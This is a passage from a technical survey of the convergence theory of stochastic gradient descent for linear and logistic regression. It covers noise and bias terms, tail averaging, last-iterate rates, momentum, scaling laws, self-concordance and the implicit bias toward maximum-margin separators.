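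The term $S$ would remain even if the targets had no noise. It measures how far SGD departs from gradient descent because SGD processes random inputs one at a time.

Suppose the eigenvalues are $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\dots,i^{-2},\dots$, with $\eta=0.1$ and $n=100{,}000$. The dividing line is 0.0001, so $k^*=100$. The large directions contribute 0.001 to $\mathcal V$ and the rest contribute about 0.0003, so the total is about 0.0013. The classical formula gives 5 even if we keep only the first million features.

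How much the bias $\mathcal B$ matters depends on the target. Starting from zero weights, $\mathcal B$ is about 0.000001 if the best weights are $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, so nearly all the error comes from noise. If every best weight is 1, $\mathcal B$ is 0.013, ten times $\mathcal V$.

For Gaussian inputs, a target that is linear plus independent noise, and $n\ge500$, Zou and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same terms, so a sharper analysis of this algorithm could improve only the constants. In the example with $\sigma=1$, the noise part of the upper bound is 0.0052, about 200 times that of the lower bound, 0.000027.

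The excess risk vanishes as $n$ grows only if $k^*$ grows more slowly than $n$ and the small eigenvalues contribute little. With eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, $k^*$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the data halves the noise term. With eigenvalues $e^{-i}$, the excess risk falls like $\ln n/n$, almost as fast as with a fixed number of features.

### Least squares, ridge regression and SGD

When there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the stored data perfectly, and ordinary least squares by convention picks the shortest. This solution also fits the noise in the targets, which adds little prediction error only if the noise is spread over many directions in which the features vary little. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance must therefore fall slowly enough to leave many such directions, but fast enough that their sum stays finite.

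Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that, when the eigenvalues are proportional to $i^{-a}$ times a power of $1/\ln(i+1)$, least squares succeeds only if $a=1$ and the logarithmic factor is suitable. SGD succeeds in that case and for every $a>1$. It takes one small step per example and hardly moves along directions with small eigenvalues, so it fits little of the noise there.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights to the least-squares loss. Its known error bounds have nearly the same form as those of SGD, except that the penalty determines the cutoff, which is $1/(\eta n)$ for SGD. A single pass of SGD with a constant step size thus has an effect comparable to that of a constant ridge penalty, although the algorithm has no explicit penalty. This effect is called implicit regularization. Zou and colleagues compare the two bounds for given settings but leave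 open how the best step size compares with the best penalty on a particular problem.

Their simulations used Gaussian inputs with 2,000 features, noise variance 1 and best weights $1/i$. With eigenvalues $1/i$, SGD fitted the training examples closely but predicted badly on new ones. With eigenvalues $1/(i\ln^2 i)$, SGD showed benign overfitting. It fitted part of the noise, so its training error fell well below the noise level, yet its test error approached the best possible. With eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, SGD predicted well without overfitting.

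A second set of simulations compared four methods on six problems with 200 features, with step sizes and penalties tuned for the best result. SGD did about as well as ridge regression on all six and much better than least squares on some. The problems are small and built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the results test the theory but provide little evidence about real data.

### Averaging only the later weights

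Averaging from the first step keeps the poor early weights in the result. Tail averaging discards them by running SGD for $s$ steps and then outputting the mean of the weights over the next $n$. In the bound of Zou and colleagues, this multiplies the starting error along each eigenvector by a further factor of $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^s$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $s=50{,}000$, this factor is about $e^{-50}$ for an eigenvalue of 0.01, which practically removes the starting error. For an eigenvalue of 0.0001, the factor is still 0.6.

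Tail averaging increases the noise because it averages fewer weights. In the example with eigenvalues $i^{-2}$ and 100,000 examples, discarding the first half raises the noise factor from 0.0013 to about 0.0021. Tail averaging is therefore worthwhile when the starting point is far from $w^*$ along large directions. It beat full averaging in the simulations with 200 features.

### The last weights

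Training code usually returns the last weights rather than an average. With noisy targets and a constant step, their error stays at the noise floor computed above, so the steps have to shrink. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, analyse a popular schedule that divides the run into about $\log_2 n$ equal stretches and halves the step after each. In their setting, the last weights attain the same error rates as the average of a constant-step run on $n/\log_2 n$ examples.

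If some weight vector predicts every target exactly, there is no noise floor, and a constant step suffices. When the inputs have length $r$ and the step is $1/r^2$, each update fits its own example perfectly. By the formula for the squared distance, the expected excess risk at each step is then $r^2/2$ times the expected drop in squared distance. These drops sum to at most the initial squared distance $D^2$, so the average excess risk over $n$ steps is at most $r^2D^2/(2n)$.

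This argument does not cover the last step, because a large drop could in principle come late. Fitting one example can raise the error on others, so the risk does not have to fall steadily. Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020), in *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent under the Noiseless Linear Model*, could bound only the best of the past iterates and posed bounding the last one as an open question.

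Evron and colleagues proved that when each step fits the current example exactly, the excess risk of the last weights falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. Attia and colleagues improved this rate to $n^{-1/2}$ and extended the result to all smooth convex losses. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong improved the rate for quadratic losses to $n^{-3/4}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, and found that their method could not give a much faster one.

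Two months later they obtained the optimal rate of $1/n$. Dereziński and Dong (2026) recount in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* that two AI models did most of the work. The algorithm is Stefan Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving a system of linear equations by processing one equation at a time, which is SGD with this step size. Google's Gemini Deep Think expressed the expected error through repeated application of one linear map $\Phi$, which reduced the question to whether $\Phi^n$ and $\Phi^{n+1}$ differ by at most a constant over $n$. It justified that inequality with a theorem that does not exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro then proved the inequality by elementary means.

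*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) extends the result to every constant step below $2/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the individual losses. The rate is again $1/n$ for quadratic losses. For general smooth convex losses it is $(1+\ln n)^3/n$, and it is not known whether the logarithms are necessary.

The proof compares the run with a copy that skips a block of $h$ updates and then continues on the same examples. The copy is statistically equivalent to the original run $h$ steps earlier, and a gradient step on the same example never moves two weight vectors farther apart, so the risk cannot differ much between the two times. The theorem for general losses is more informative about rates than about practical sample sizes. With $L=D=1$ and step 1, the excess risk never exceeds 0.5, but the theorem's constant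 of 1,056 and its logarithms keep the bound above that value until after ten million examples.

### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous movement to each update, so steps in a consistent direction grow larger. In gradient descent on a strongly convex quadratic, it reduces the number of steps from the order of the condition number, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, to the order of its square root. Agarwal and colleagues' lower bounds imply that momentum can't improve the worst-case rate for general convex problems with noisy gradients. It does help in linear prediction, which has more structure than the general convex problem.

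For the streaming setting, define $\kappa=r^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. If the target is linear plus independent noise, SGD with tail averaging reaches an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ after roughly

$$\kappa\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\sigma^2d}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, leaving out constants. The first term is the time it takes for the starting error to fade, and the second is the unavoidable cost of the noise. As Chen and colleagues report, Jain and colleagues proved in 2018 that momentum lowers the first term to about $\sqrt{\kappa\tilde\kappa}$, up to logarithms, and leaves the second unchanged. The statistical condition number $\tilde\kappa$ is the smallest number with $\mathbb E[(x^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}x)\,xx^{\mathsf T}]\preceq\tilde\kappa H$. It is never larger than $\kappa$, and for Gaussian inputs one can take $\tilde\kappa=3d$ and $\kappa=3\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/\mu$.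 Some dependence on $\tilde\kappa$ is natural, since even without noise it takes $d$ equations to determine $d$ unknown weights.

With 100 Gaussian features and eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, $\kappa$ is about 49,000 and $\tilde\kappa$ is 300, so momentum lowers the first term from 49,000 to about 3,800. At $\sigma=1$, this saving is large when $\varepsilon=0.01$, where the noise term is 10,000, but small when $\varepsilon=0.001$, where the noise term is 100,000. If the eigenvalues are equal, $\kappa=\tilde\kappa$ and momentum saves nothing.

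Jain and colleagues left open whether momentum still helps when the target is not linear plus noise, and whether it helps for other losses. Chen and colleagues show that it does in both cases, using an algorithm with two nested loops. The outer loop replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current weights. The inner loop minimises that approximation with momentum on fresh examples and returns the average of its later weights. The outer loop then applies momentum to these averages.

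Their result assumes that the curvature of the loss in the output lies between two positive numbers with ratio $\rho$. The starting error then takes about $\sqrt{\rho\kappa\tilde\kappa}+\rho^2\tilde\kappa$ examples to fade, compared with $\rho^2\kappa$ for the earlier streaming method of Frostig and colleagues, which reduces the gradient noise without momentum. For the squared loss $\rho=1$, and the result matches that of Jain and colleagues up to logarithms. If the target isn't linear plus noise, the number of examples needed includes an extra term that grows only like $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$, so the noise term dominates it at high accuracy. The algorithm needs $\kappa$, $\tilde\kappa$ and similar constants in advance to set its steps, and in practice nobody knows them exactly.

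### Scaling laws

The effective dimension also helps to explain a pattern in the training of large neural networks. Their test error often follows a scaling law,

$$R(M,n)\approx R^*+\frac{c_1}{M^{a_1}}+\frac{c_2}{n^{a_2}},$$

where $M$ is the number of weights, $n$ the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $a_1\approx0.34$ and $a_2\approx0.28$ in 2022. Lin and colleagues point out that this formula is puzzling from the standpoint of statistics. A larger model should absorb more noise, so the error should contain a variance term that grows with $M$, and no such term shows up in the fits.

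Their model of the situation is linear regression with infinitely many Gaussian features, eigenvalues $i^{-a}$ for some $a>1$, and a random target of comparable strength in every direction. The learner sees only $M$ random combinations of the features and fits $M$ weights in a single pass, with the halving schedule for the steps. Lin and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the excess over the noise is

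$$\frac1{M^{a-1}}+\frac1{n^{(a-1)/a}} .$$

This has the form of the scaling law. The first term is the error from using only $M$ combinations, and the second is the bias that remains after $n$ steps. The variance is of order $\min(M,(\eta n)^{1/a})/n$, where $\eta$ is the initial step size. For these eigenvalues, $(\eta n)^{1/a}$ is the effective dimension, so once $M$ exceeds it, adding weights does not increase the order of the variance.

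In the formulas of Lin and colleagues, the variance shrinks at the same rate as the bias when the model is large and the step is constant. It is therefore part of the second term and not negligible next to it, which is slightly weaker than their claim that the variance is strictly smaller in order than the other terms. Either way, the fitted formula has no separate term for the variance.

In simulations with $a=1.5$, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 0.5 and 0.33. With $a=2$ they were 1.07 and 0.49, against 1 and 0.5. In theory, the best way to divide a computing budget $C=Mn$ is to take $M$ of order $C^{1/(a+1)}$ and $n$ of order $C^{a/(a+1)}$. With $a=2$ and $C=10^{12}$, this means about ten thousand weights and a hundred million examples, ignoring constants.

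A step that shrinks as the dataset grows sometimes gives a lower error than a constant one. If the target lies mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, the bias falls quickly, and with a constant step the variance becomes the larger term. Lin and colleagues measure this concentration by a number $b$, which is larger for easier targets and equals $a$ in the case above. For $a=2$, $b=2.5$ and a large model, a constant step gives an error of order $n^{-0.5}$, while a step proportional to $n^{-0.2}$ gives $n^{-0.6}$.

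With $a=1.34$, the theory gives exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.25 for data, close to the estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues for language models. Besiroglu and colleagues revised those estimates in 2024 to 0.35 and 0.37. No choice of $a$ and $b$ reproduces the revised exponents, because in the linear theory the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for model size. The gap of 0.02 between the revised exponents may lie within the error of the fits, and a language model is in any case far from a linear predictor.

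Experiments with repeated data provide indirect support. Muennighoff and colleagues trained language models for up to seven passes over the data and found that the simple law no longer fitted. Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra passes weaken the implicit regularization of a single pass, so the variance becomes visible. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes one pass and several passes in the same linear model, with batch sizes that change during training. For a fixed number of updates, the batch sizes affect only the noise part of the error, in which the noise from each update is weighted by how much of it remains in the final predictor.

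## Cross-entropy when a finite best predictor exists

The best weights for cross-entropy are finite when the classes overlap, because every weight vector then misclassifies some examples. Scaling up the weights increases the loss on those examples in proportion to the scale, so the risk eventually rises. Random labels produce this overlap. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, study Gaussian inputs whose label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-w^*\cdot x})$. The population risk then has a single minimum, at $w^*$. A finite sample can still be separable, but with more examples than features the probability of this falls exponentially in $n$.

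The simplest case has one weight, the constant input $x=1$, and a label that is 1 in 80% of draws. The risk is $\ln(1+e^w)-0.8w$. It reaches its minimum at $w^*=\ln4\approx1.386$, where the predicted probability is 0.8.

### Where the constant-step average settles

With a constant step size $\eta$, the weights keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution eventually stops changing. An update then leaves the mean weight unchanged, so the gradient $\nabla R(w)$ averages to zero over this stationary distribution. For the squared loss, the gradient is linear in $w$, so the mean is exactly $w^*$.

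The cross-entropy gradient is nonlinear in the weights. In the small example the stationary condition is $\mathbb E[p(w)]=0.8$, where $p(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$. This function flattens as it rises above one half, so an upward fluctuation from 1.386 changes $p$ less than an equal downward one. If the weights fluctuated around 1.386, the average of $p$ would therefore be below 0.8, so the mean weight must be higher. For small steps the fluctuations have variance $\eta/2$, and expanding $p$ to second order puts the mean at about $1.386+0.15\,\eta$, which is 1.446 for $\eta=0.4$.

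For strongly convex risks, Bach's 2026 survey gives the mean as $w^*+\eta\Delta+o(\eta)$, where the vector $\Delta$ does not depend on the step size. Because the risk is flat at its minimum, this error of order $\eta$ in the mean causes an excess risk of order $\eta^2$, compared with order $\eta$ without averaging. In the example with $\eta=0.4$, the excess risk is 0.0003 with averaging and 0.016 without, so averaging still helps a great deal. In Bach and Moulines's simulations with 20 Gaussian features, the curves levelled off at heights proportional to $\eta^2$ with averaging and $\eta$ without.

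*Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) reduces this error by running SGD twice, with steps $\eta$ and $2\eta$, and outputting twice the first average minus the second. The terms in $\Delta$ cancel, which leaves an error of order $\eta^2$ in the weights and slightly more variance. With steps of 0.2 and 0.4, the example gives $2\cdot1.416-1.446=1.386$. The proof requires strong convexity, which cross-entropy has only on a bounded region or with an added penalty.

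### Self-concordance

Letting the step shrink as $n$ grows also removes the bias, but the general convex proof then gives only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate. A faster rate needs curvature. That of cross-entropy fades as the scores grow, but a property of the loss limits how quickly. Differentiating $\ell''=p(1-p)$ once more in the score gives $\ell'''=p(1-p)(1-2p)$, so

$$|\ell'''|\le\ell'' .$$

This is the (generalized) self-concordance condition. It means that the logarithm of $\ell''$ has a slope between $-1$ and $1$, and hence that a change of $u$ in the score changes the curvature by a factor of at most $e^{|u|}$. Let $H$ now denote the Hessian of the risk at $w^*$, and let $r$ bound the length of the inputs. Then

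$$e^{-r\|w-w^*\|}\,H\;\preceq\;\nabla^2R(w)\;\preceq\;e^{r\|w-w^*\|}\,H .$$

Within a distance $1/r$ of the best weights, the curvature in every direction differs from its value at those weights by at most a factor of 2.72.

Let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. Integrating the lower bound along the line from $w^*$ to $w$ shows that the excess risk is at most $2\|\nabla R(w)\|^2/\mu$ once the gradient at $w$ is shorter than $3\mu/(4r)$. A strongly convex function satisfies the same kind of inequality, but here $\mu$ is the curvature at one point, not the minimum over a region. Because the gradient is not linear in $w$, the average of the gradients along the run can differ from the gradient at the averaged weights, but self-concordance also bounds this difference by $r$ times the average excess risk along the run.

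Bach's 2013 paper combines these facts to analyze plain averaged SGD with the constant step $1/(2r^2\sqrt n)$. The average excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as for any convex loss. Adding up the updates shows that the average gradient is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the gradient at the averaged weights is too. Squaring that gradient and dividing by $\mu$ gives an excess risk of order $r^2/(\mu n)$. The step size does not depend on $\mu$, so the algorithm adapts to the curvature without needing its value. If $\mu$ is tiny, the $1/\sqrt n$ bound still holds.

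The faster rate takes over when $\mu$ exceeds about $r^2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.001 for $r=1$ and a million examples. The eigenvalues of $H$ sum to at most $\tfrac14$, so $\mu$ can exceed 0.001 only if the problem has at most 250 features.

### A Newton step on fresh examples

Bach and Moulines remove the dependence on $\mu$ with a method in two stages. In the first, $n$ steps of averaged SGD with the step size above produce a rough estimate $\tilde w$. The second stage replaces the loss on each new example by its second-order expansion around $\tilde w$ and runs averaged SGD with a constant step on another $n$ examples:

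$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\big[\ell'(\tilde w\cdot x_t,y_t)+\ell''(\tilde w\cdot x_t,y_t)\,(w_t-\tilde w)\cdot x_t\big]\,x_t .$$

Each step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. The expression in brackets is linear in $w_t$, so the average converges to the minimizer of the expanded risk, which is the point one step of Newton's method from $\tilde w$ would reach. A Newton step roughly squares a small error, so it reduces the first stage's excess risk from order $1/\sqrt n$ to order $1/n$.

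The theorem uses two constants besides $r$, $d$ and the starting distance $D$. The number $\rho$ compares the spread of the inputs with the curvature at the optimum, $\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}]\preceq\rho H$, and is at least 4. The number $\beta\ge1$ limits how heavy the tails of the inputs are. If $n\ge(19+9rD)^4$, the expected excess risk is at most

$$\frac{\beta^{3/2}\rho^3d}{n}\,(16\,rD+19)^4 .$$

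When $rD=1$, the theorem requires at least $28^4=614{,}656$ examples per stage, more than the whole forest-cover dataset contains. Even with that many examples, the bound is uninformative. With a single feature and the smallest possible constants, $\rho=4$ and $\beta=1$, it equals 96 million divided by $n$. Keeping the starting weights gives an excess risk of at most 0.125, and the bound improves on this only when $n$ exceeds 768 million.

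The bound is weaker on real data. Bach and Moulines estimated $\rho=160$ and $\beta=960$ for the forest-cover records, which have 55 features, and at those values the bound stays above 1 until about $10^{19}$ examples. The theorem is therefore evidence only about the rate, and Bach and Moulines call their bounds vacuous when $d$ and $\beta$ are very large. Still, $\rho$ is much smaller than the constant in earlier analyses, the reciprocal of the smallest curvature on any example, which is $3\times10^{12}$ for the same records.

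In Bach and Moulines's experiments, the two-stage method got temporarily worse when it switched stages. A variant that re-expands the loss around the running average at every step did better. On real data it consistently beat constant-step averaged SGD, which failed to reach the optimum on three datasets. These runs drew records with replacement for up to a hundred passes. Bach and Moulines had no convergence proof for the variant. The momentum method of Chen and colleagues also relies on repeated quadratic expansions.

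### The price of large weights

Both fast rates include a constant that depends on the data, $1/\mu$ for one and $\rho$ for the other. *Logistic Regression* (Hazan, Koren and Levy, 2014) shows how large this constant can get when inputs have length at most 1 and weights have length at most $B$. Gradient descent guarantees an excess risk of order $B/\sqrt n$, and a second-order method, Online Newton Step, guarantees roughly $e^Bd/n$. The paper proves that no algorithm that outputs a weight vector can achieve $1/n$ with only a polynomial factor in $B$. As long as $n$ is at most of order $e^B$, every such algorithm has an excess risk of order at least $\sqrt{B/n}$ on some distribution with two or more features.

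The construction makes the logistic loss behave like a linear function. It folds the label into the input, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{w\cdot x})$ and a negative score $w\cdot x$ means a correct prediction. Most examples are a very short input, $(0,-1/B)$, which pulls the weights upward. At most one example in $B$ is a long input that points up and to the left or up and to the right. When left and right are equally likely, the best weights are $(0,\,0.9B)$. At these weights, both long inputs have a score of $0.64B$, so the model misclassifies them with high confidence, and the loss is almost exactly linear in that range.

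If we tilt the odds between left and right by $\varepsilon$, the risk slopes sideways with almost no curvature to oppose the slope, and weights on the wrong side have an excess risk of at least $\varepsilon/20$. Finding the correct side is the biased coin problem again, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ long inputs, and so $B/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

The adaptive results do not contradict the lower bound because, in this construction, the sideways curvature at the optimum is exponentially small in $B$, so $1/\mu$ and $\rho$ are exponentially large. With two features, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound $e^Bd/n$ becomes better than $B/\sqrt n$ after about 19 million examples if $B=10$, and after about $2\times10^{15}$ if $B=20$. With a single feature, the optimal rate in that range of $n$ is instead $n^{-2/3}$, because there is no sideways direction.

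Excess risk can also grow with the number of features. Ghosh and colleagues consider targets that depend on only $s$ of the $d$ features. Any algorithm whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are rotated has an excess risk of order at least $(d-1)/n$. This includes SGD started from zero, because its updates only add multiples of the inputs. Gradient descent with each weight written as a product $u_iv_i$ achieves order $s\ln d/n$. With $d=10{,}000$, $s=10$ and a million examples, the two rates are about 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

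### Predicting with many weight vectors at once

The lower bound of Hazan and colleagues applies to algorithms that must choose one weight vector before seeing the next input. Foster, Kale and colleagues drop that restriction in *Logistic Regression* (2018). Their algorithm is improper, meaning its predictions need not come from any single linear predictor. It keeps a probability distribution over all weight vectors of length at most $B$, with density proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, where $L(w)$ is the total loss of $w$ on the examples so far. For each new input, it averages the class probabilities given by these weight vectors under that distribution.

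The proof is short because cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of a probability. Averaging the probabilities averages $e^{-\text{loss}}$ exactly, a property known as mixability. The losses of the algorithm therefore telescope, and their total after $n$ examples is

$$-\ln\,\operatorname*{avg}_{\|w\|\le B}\,e^{-L(w)} .$$

For any competitor $u$, a fraction $(2Bn)^{-d}$ of the ball lies within $1/n$ of $u$, and every weight vector in that part has a total loss of at most $L(u)+1$. So the algorithm's total loss is at most $L(u)+1+d\ln(2Bn)$.

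The regret bound now depends on the logarithm of the norm. With $d=2$, $B=20$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound on average regret is 0.0027, compared with 0.2 for gradient descent, and doubling $B$ adds 1.4 to the bound on total regret. Online-to-batch conversion gives an expected excess risk of order $d\ln(Bn)/n$. Foster and colleagues also prove that the logarithm of $B$ cannot be removed.

The average over weight vectors is hard to compute. It has no closed form, and although sampling methods approximate it in polynomial time, Foster and colleagues say the algorithm is not practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) is about finding a faster one. None of this improves the guarantee for SGD itself, which outputs a single weight vector.

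### Many classes and text-like data

Most of this carries over to $K$ classes. Bach's adaptivity theorem covers softmax regression with bounded features, and the regret of the improper algorithm becomes of order $dK\ln(Bn/(dK))$. These worst-case bounds are loose for large $K$. In language modeling, the classes are tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) with very unequal frequencies. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is proportional to $1/k$.

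Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, derive the risk curve for a model of this situation. Class $i$ has frequency $\pi_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and an input is the mean vector of its class plus noise of size $\sigma$. The class means have length 1 and are orthogonal. One-pass SGD starts from zero, and training time is $t=\eta n$. SGD learns the classes in order of frequency, class $i$ at a time of about $\ln K/\pi_i$. By time $t$ it has learned about $(t/\ln K)^{1/\alpha}$ classes, and each example from the others still costs about $\ln K$. For $\alpha>1$, adding up the remaining frequencies gives a risk of order

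$$(\ln K)^{2-1/\alpha}\;t^{-(1-1/\alpha)} .$$

Before this, the risk stays at about $\ln K$, and once SGD has learned every class, the risk falls like $K/t$. In between, it falls like $t^{-1/2}$ when $\alpha=2$, but only logarithmically in $t$ when $\alpha=1$, the value in Zipf's law.

The theorem holds only up to a time of order $1/\sigma$, before the overlap between classes has much effect. With 2,048 classes, $\alpha=2$ and $\sigma=0.01$, that is long enough to guarantee that the model learns only about the first three classes, ignoring constants. In simulations with noise, the risk later falls more slowly than the law predicts, and Tsiolis and colleagues do not explain this slower phase.

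The theorem also requires the step size to shrink with the length of the run. Within one run at $\alpha=2$, the risk falls like $n^{-1/2}$. But $\eta$ must be at most of order $t^{-5/2}$ for a run of length $t$, so the run needs about $t^{7/2}$ examples, and the guaranteed risk at the end falls only like $n^{-1/7}$ as runs get longer. This condition on $\eta$ is sufficient but may be far from necessary.

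Limiting the model to the $m$ leading principal components of the inputs adds a term $m^{-(\alpha-1)}\ln K$. Lin and colleagues found the same exponents for model size and time in linear regression. They used a random projection of the inputs, which would not add this term here, since about $\ln K$ random combinations already keep the classes apart. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) studies the squared loss for a model that predicts each token from the previous one. The error from limited model size is also a power law with exponent $\alpha-1$ in that model when $\alpha>1$, and is logarithmic at $\alpha=1$.

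The slow learning of rare classes is partly due to gradient descent itself. For the same kind of prediction under Zipf's law, *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) shows that sign descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, needs a number of iterations that grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size. When the vocabulary is large, this is far fewer than gradient descent needs.

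With cross-entropy, the excess risk can also fall as a power law when the data contain no power law. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) trains a one-layer softmax model to match another such model with weights $W^*$, so a finite best predictor exists. When the target probabilities are concentrated on few classes, the excess risk falls like $t^{-1/3}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) obtains the same exponent for online training on hard labels.

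Users of a classifier may care more about its errors than its cross-entropy. *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (2026) compares the two for full-batch gradient descent on labels from a softmax model with Gaussian inputs. The excess cross-entropy and the excess error rate shrink at the same rate. The fraction of inputs on which the trained model and the true model choose different classes shrinks more slowly, as the square root of the excess cross-entropy, because most of these disagreements occur near a boundary between classes, where either choice is almost equally good.

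## Cross-entropy when the classes can be separated perfectly

If a hyperplane separates two classes without error, no weights minimize the cross-entropy loss. Suppose we flip the sign of every input whose label is 0, so that a correct prediction always means a positive score $w\cdot x$. The loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. Inputs have length at most 1, and separability means that some unit vector $u$ satisfies $u\cdot x\ge\gamma$ for every input, where $\gamma>0$ is the margin. For any $c>0$, the weights $cu$ have a loss of at most $\ln(1+e^{-c\gamma})$. With $\gamma=0.1$, this bound is 0.31 at $c=10$ and 0.000045 at $c=100$. Increasing $c$ always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

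The loss also has no stationary point at finite weights. The gradient on one example is $-q\,x$, where $q=1/(1+e^{w\cdot x})$ is the probability that the model gives the wrong class. Since $q$ is positive and $u\cdot x\ge\gamma$, the gradient always has a negative inner product with $u$. Bounds that rely on the curvature at the best weights are therefore vacuous, as are those that rely on the distance to them.

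Most of the theory for this case covers gradient descent on $n$ stored examples, where each step uses the average gradient over all of them. These results bound the training loss $\hat R(w)$, and only some of them carry over to a single pass through the data.

### Where the weights go

With one weight and the input $x=1$, the gradient is about $-e^{-w}$ once $w$ is large. If the steps are small, $w$ then follows $dw/dt=\eta e^{-w}$, which gives $w\approx\ln(\eta t)$ and a loss of about $1/(\eta t)$.

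Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens on every separable dataset. Their step must be small enough for the descent lemma, by which a gradient step below $2/L$ cannot raise an $L$-smooth loss. The weights after $t$ steps are

$$w_t=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho_t ,$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $\hat w\cdot x_i\ge1$ for every example, and the remainder $\rho_t$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat w$ points along the maximum-margin separator, the one whose nearest example is as far away as possible. Nothing in the loss refers to the margin, so this preference comes from the algorithm. It is called an implicit bias.

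The bias arises because the examples closest to the hyperplane come to dominate the gradient. Suppose two examples have scores 1 and 1.5. When the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 15, and the closer example has about $e^5\approx148$ times as much weight in the gradient. In the limit, the direction of the weights is a positive combination of the closest examples, the support vectors, which is the optimality condition for the maximum-margin separator.

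The proof is short for the loss $e^{-w\cdot x}$ and infinitely small steps. Choose a fixed vector $\tilde w$ so that the support vectors, weighted by $e^{-\tilde w\cdot x_i}$, add up to $\hat w$. Then follow the squared length of $r=w_t-\hat w\ln t-\tilde w$. Its growth rate is twice the sum of two parts. Each support vector contributes

$$\frac1t\,e^{-\tilde w\cdot x_i}\,\big(e^{-r\cdot x_i}-1\big)\,r\cdot x_i ,$$

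which is never positive, because $z(e^{-z}-1)\le0$ for every $z$. The other examples contribute at most a constant times $t^{-\theta}$, where $\theta>1$ is the smallest value of $\hat w\cdot x_i$ among them. That has a finite integral, so $r$ stays bounded.

The loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction only like $1/\ln t$, so halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps takes 1,000,000 steps in total. Vardi's survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), cites a result by Shamir that makes this slow convergence less worrying. The weights have a good margin on most of the examples long before their direction has converged, and this is enough for good predictions on new data.

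A sample can be separable even when the distribution is not. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies a held-out example, the loss on that example grows like $\ln t$ as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, although their theorem does not cover such a network. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. The bias toward the maximum-margin separator also depends on the optimizer. In their experiments, momentum left the bias unchanged, while Adam, which adapts the step for each weight, led to a different separator.

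### The perceptron's mistake bound

The perceptron, a much older algorithm, starts from $w=0$, reads examples one at a time, and adds $x$ to $w$ whenever $w\cdot x\le0$. Novikoff proved in 1962 that it makes at most $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes on a sequence of any length, without assuming that the examples are drawn from a distribution.

The proof compares two quantities after $M$ mistakes. Each mistake adds an input with $u\cdot x\ge\gamma$, so $w\cdot u\ge M\gamma$. Each mistake also changes the squared length of the weights by $2\,w\cdot x+\|x\|^2$, which is at most 1 because $w\cdot x\le0$, so $\|w\|\le\sqrt M$. An inner product with a unit vector cannot exceed the length, and therefore

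$$M\gamma\le w\cdot u\le\|w\|\le\sqrt M ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\frac1{\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes. After a run on 10,000 independent draws, weights picked at random from that run therefore misclassify a fresh example with probability at most 1%. Neither bound depends on the number of features.

In the worst case, no online method whose weights are combinations of past gradients improves on the perceptron by more than a factor of two. Suppose the inputs are $1/\gamma^2$ perpendicular unit vectors with arbitrary signs, which are separable with margin exactly $\gamma$. Weights built from the earlier inputs give each new one a score of zero, so the perceptron errs on all of them. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that every method of this kind, whatever its starting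 point, makes at least $\min(1/(2\gamma^2),t)$ mistakes in $t$ steps in the worst case.

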